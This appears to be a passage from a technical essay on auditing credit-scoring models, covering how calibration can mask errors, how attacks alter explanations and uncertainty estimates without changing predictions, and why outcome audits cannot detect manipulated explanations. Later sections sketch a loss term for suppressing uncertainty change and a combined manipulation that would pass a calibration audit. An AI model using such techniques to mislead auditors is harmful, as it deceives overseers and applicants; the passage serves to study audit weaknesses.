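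Errors can cancel within a bin too. Suppose 100 applicants have a stated confidence of 60%. The lender has lowered the confidence for 20 of them, and the model is right about 19 of those. It has raised the confidence for the other 80, and the model is right about only 41 of those. The model is right about 60 of the 100 applicants overall, so the bin appears perfectly calibrated. Average coverage in conformal prediction has the same weakness, and the remedy is similar. It is to check calibration separately for each group that a lender might want to exclude. Even then, good calibration does not guarantee that the model ranks applicants correctly. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

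### What outcomes can check

An attacker can distort both explanations and uncertainty estimates through the input or the model without changing the predicted label. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) sorts attacks on explanations by whether they change the data, the model or both, and the same division fits attacks on uncertainty. Both kinds of attack can work without full knowledge of the model. *eXIAA* (2025) alters saliency maps without access to the network's weights, and Arce and colleagues found that attacks designed on one Bayesian network worked almost as well on another with a different architecture.

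Outcomes can show that a stated confidence is wrong, but no number of repaid loans can show whether a score depended on income or tax. The two formulas in the tax example have the same calibration error, so they would both pass the audit or both fail it. The same is true of a model before and after any manipulation that changes its explanations but not its outputs on real data.

A zero-knowledge proof could still establish that an explanation came from the committed model, which would stop a lender from inventing one. It would not show whether the model was designed to mislead. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about confidence, since weights chosen to mislead can produce a misleading result even when the computation is correct. They can check for this by comparing the model's confidence with outcomes.

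This advantage applies to groups rather than individuals. Ledda and colleagues note in their 2023 study that uncertainty estimates have no ground truth, so one can judge them only by how well they track errors overall. One applicant's repayment cannot show whether 60% was the right confidence for her. But some explanations can be checked individually. Anyone who can query the model can enter the change a counterfactual recommends and see whether the decision changes. Stradiotti and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,050 explanations, but such ratings measure whether people find an explanation satisfactory, not whether it describes the model.

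Calibration on reference data does not protect against input manipulation either, because the reference data does not include the altered inputs. It may not be enough even when nobody is trying to manipulate the explanation. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* that image classifiers often give unreliable probabilities for the altered images that some explanation methods feed them, and proved that this makes the explanations worse. Recalibrating the classifiers for such images, without changing their original predictions, produced explanations that better matched the objects' locations.

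### Attacking both at once

No published study seems to have attacked an explanation and an uncertainty estimate together. The closest is *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), which changes the prediction to a chosen class while keeping the explanation plausible. On one dataset, an ordinary attack succeeded 85% of the time but reduced the explanation's agreement with the original to 0.26. The new attack succeeded equally often and kept agreement at 0.85.

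The 2019 attack that gave images a chosen saliency map may have come close without trying. It held all the class probabilities almost constant, so any uncertainty score calculated from them, such as entropy, would hardly have changed either. The disagreement within an ensemble might have risen, but nobody measured it. An attacker who wanted to suppress it could add a third term to that attack's loss:

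λ (u(x′) − u(x))²

Here u is the uncertainty estimate, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a change in it. This attack is easy in the earlier example of a posterior over versions of max(x₁, x₂), though whether it would work on a large network is an open question. Suppose the position of the crease has a standard deviation of 0.001. At (1.003, 1), 99.9% of the versions have the gradient (1, 0), and at (1, 1.003), 99.9% have (0, 1). The average output is the same at both points, as is the standard deviation of each gradient entry, 0.04, and the predictions vary even less at the second point. Moving the input by about 0.004 therefore reverses the explanation without raising any of these uncertainty estimates. The gradients vary widely across versions only at the points in between, which the attacker can skip.

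A dishonest builder could also combine the two manipulations, first lowering the model's confidence for a targeted group and then changing its explanations without affecting its outputs on real data. A calibration audit might detect the lowered confidence but not the false explanations.
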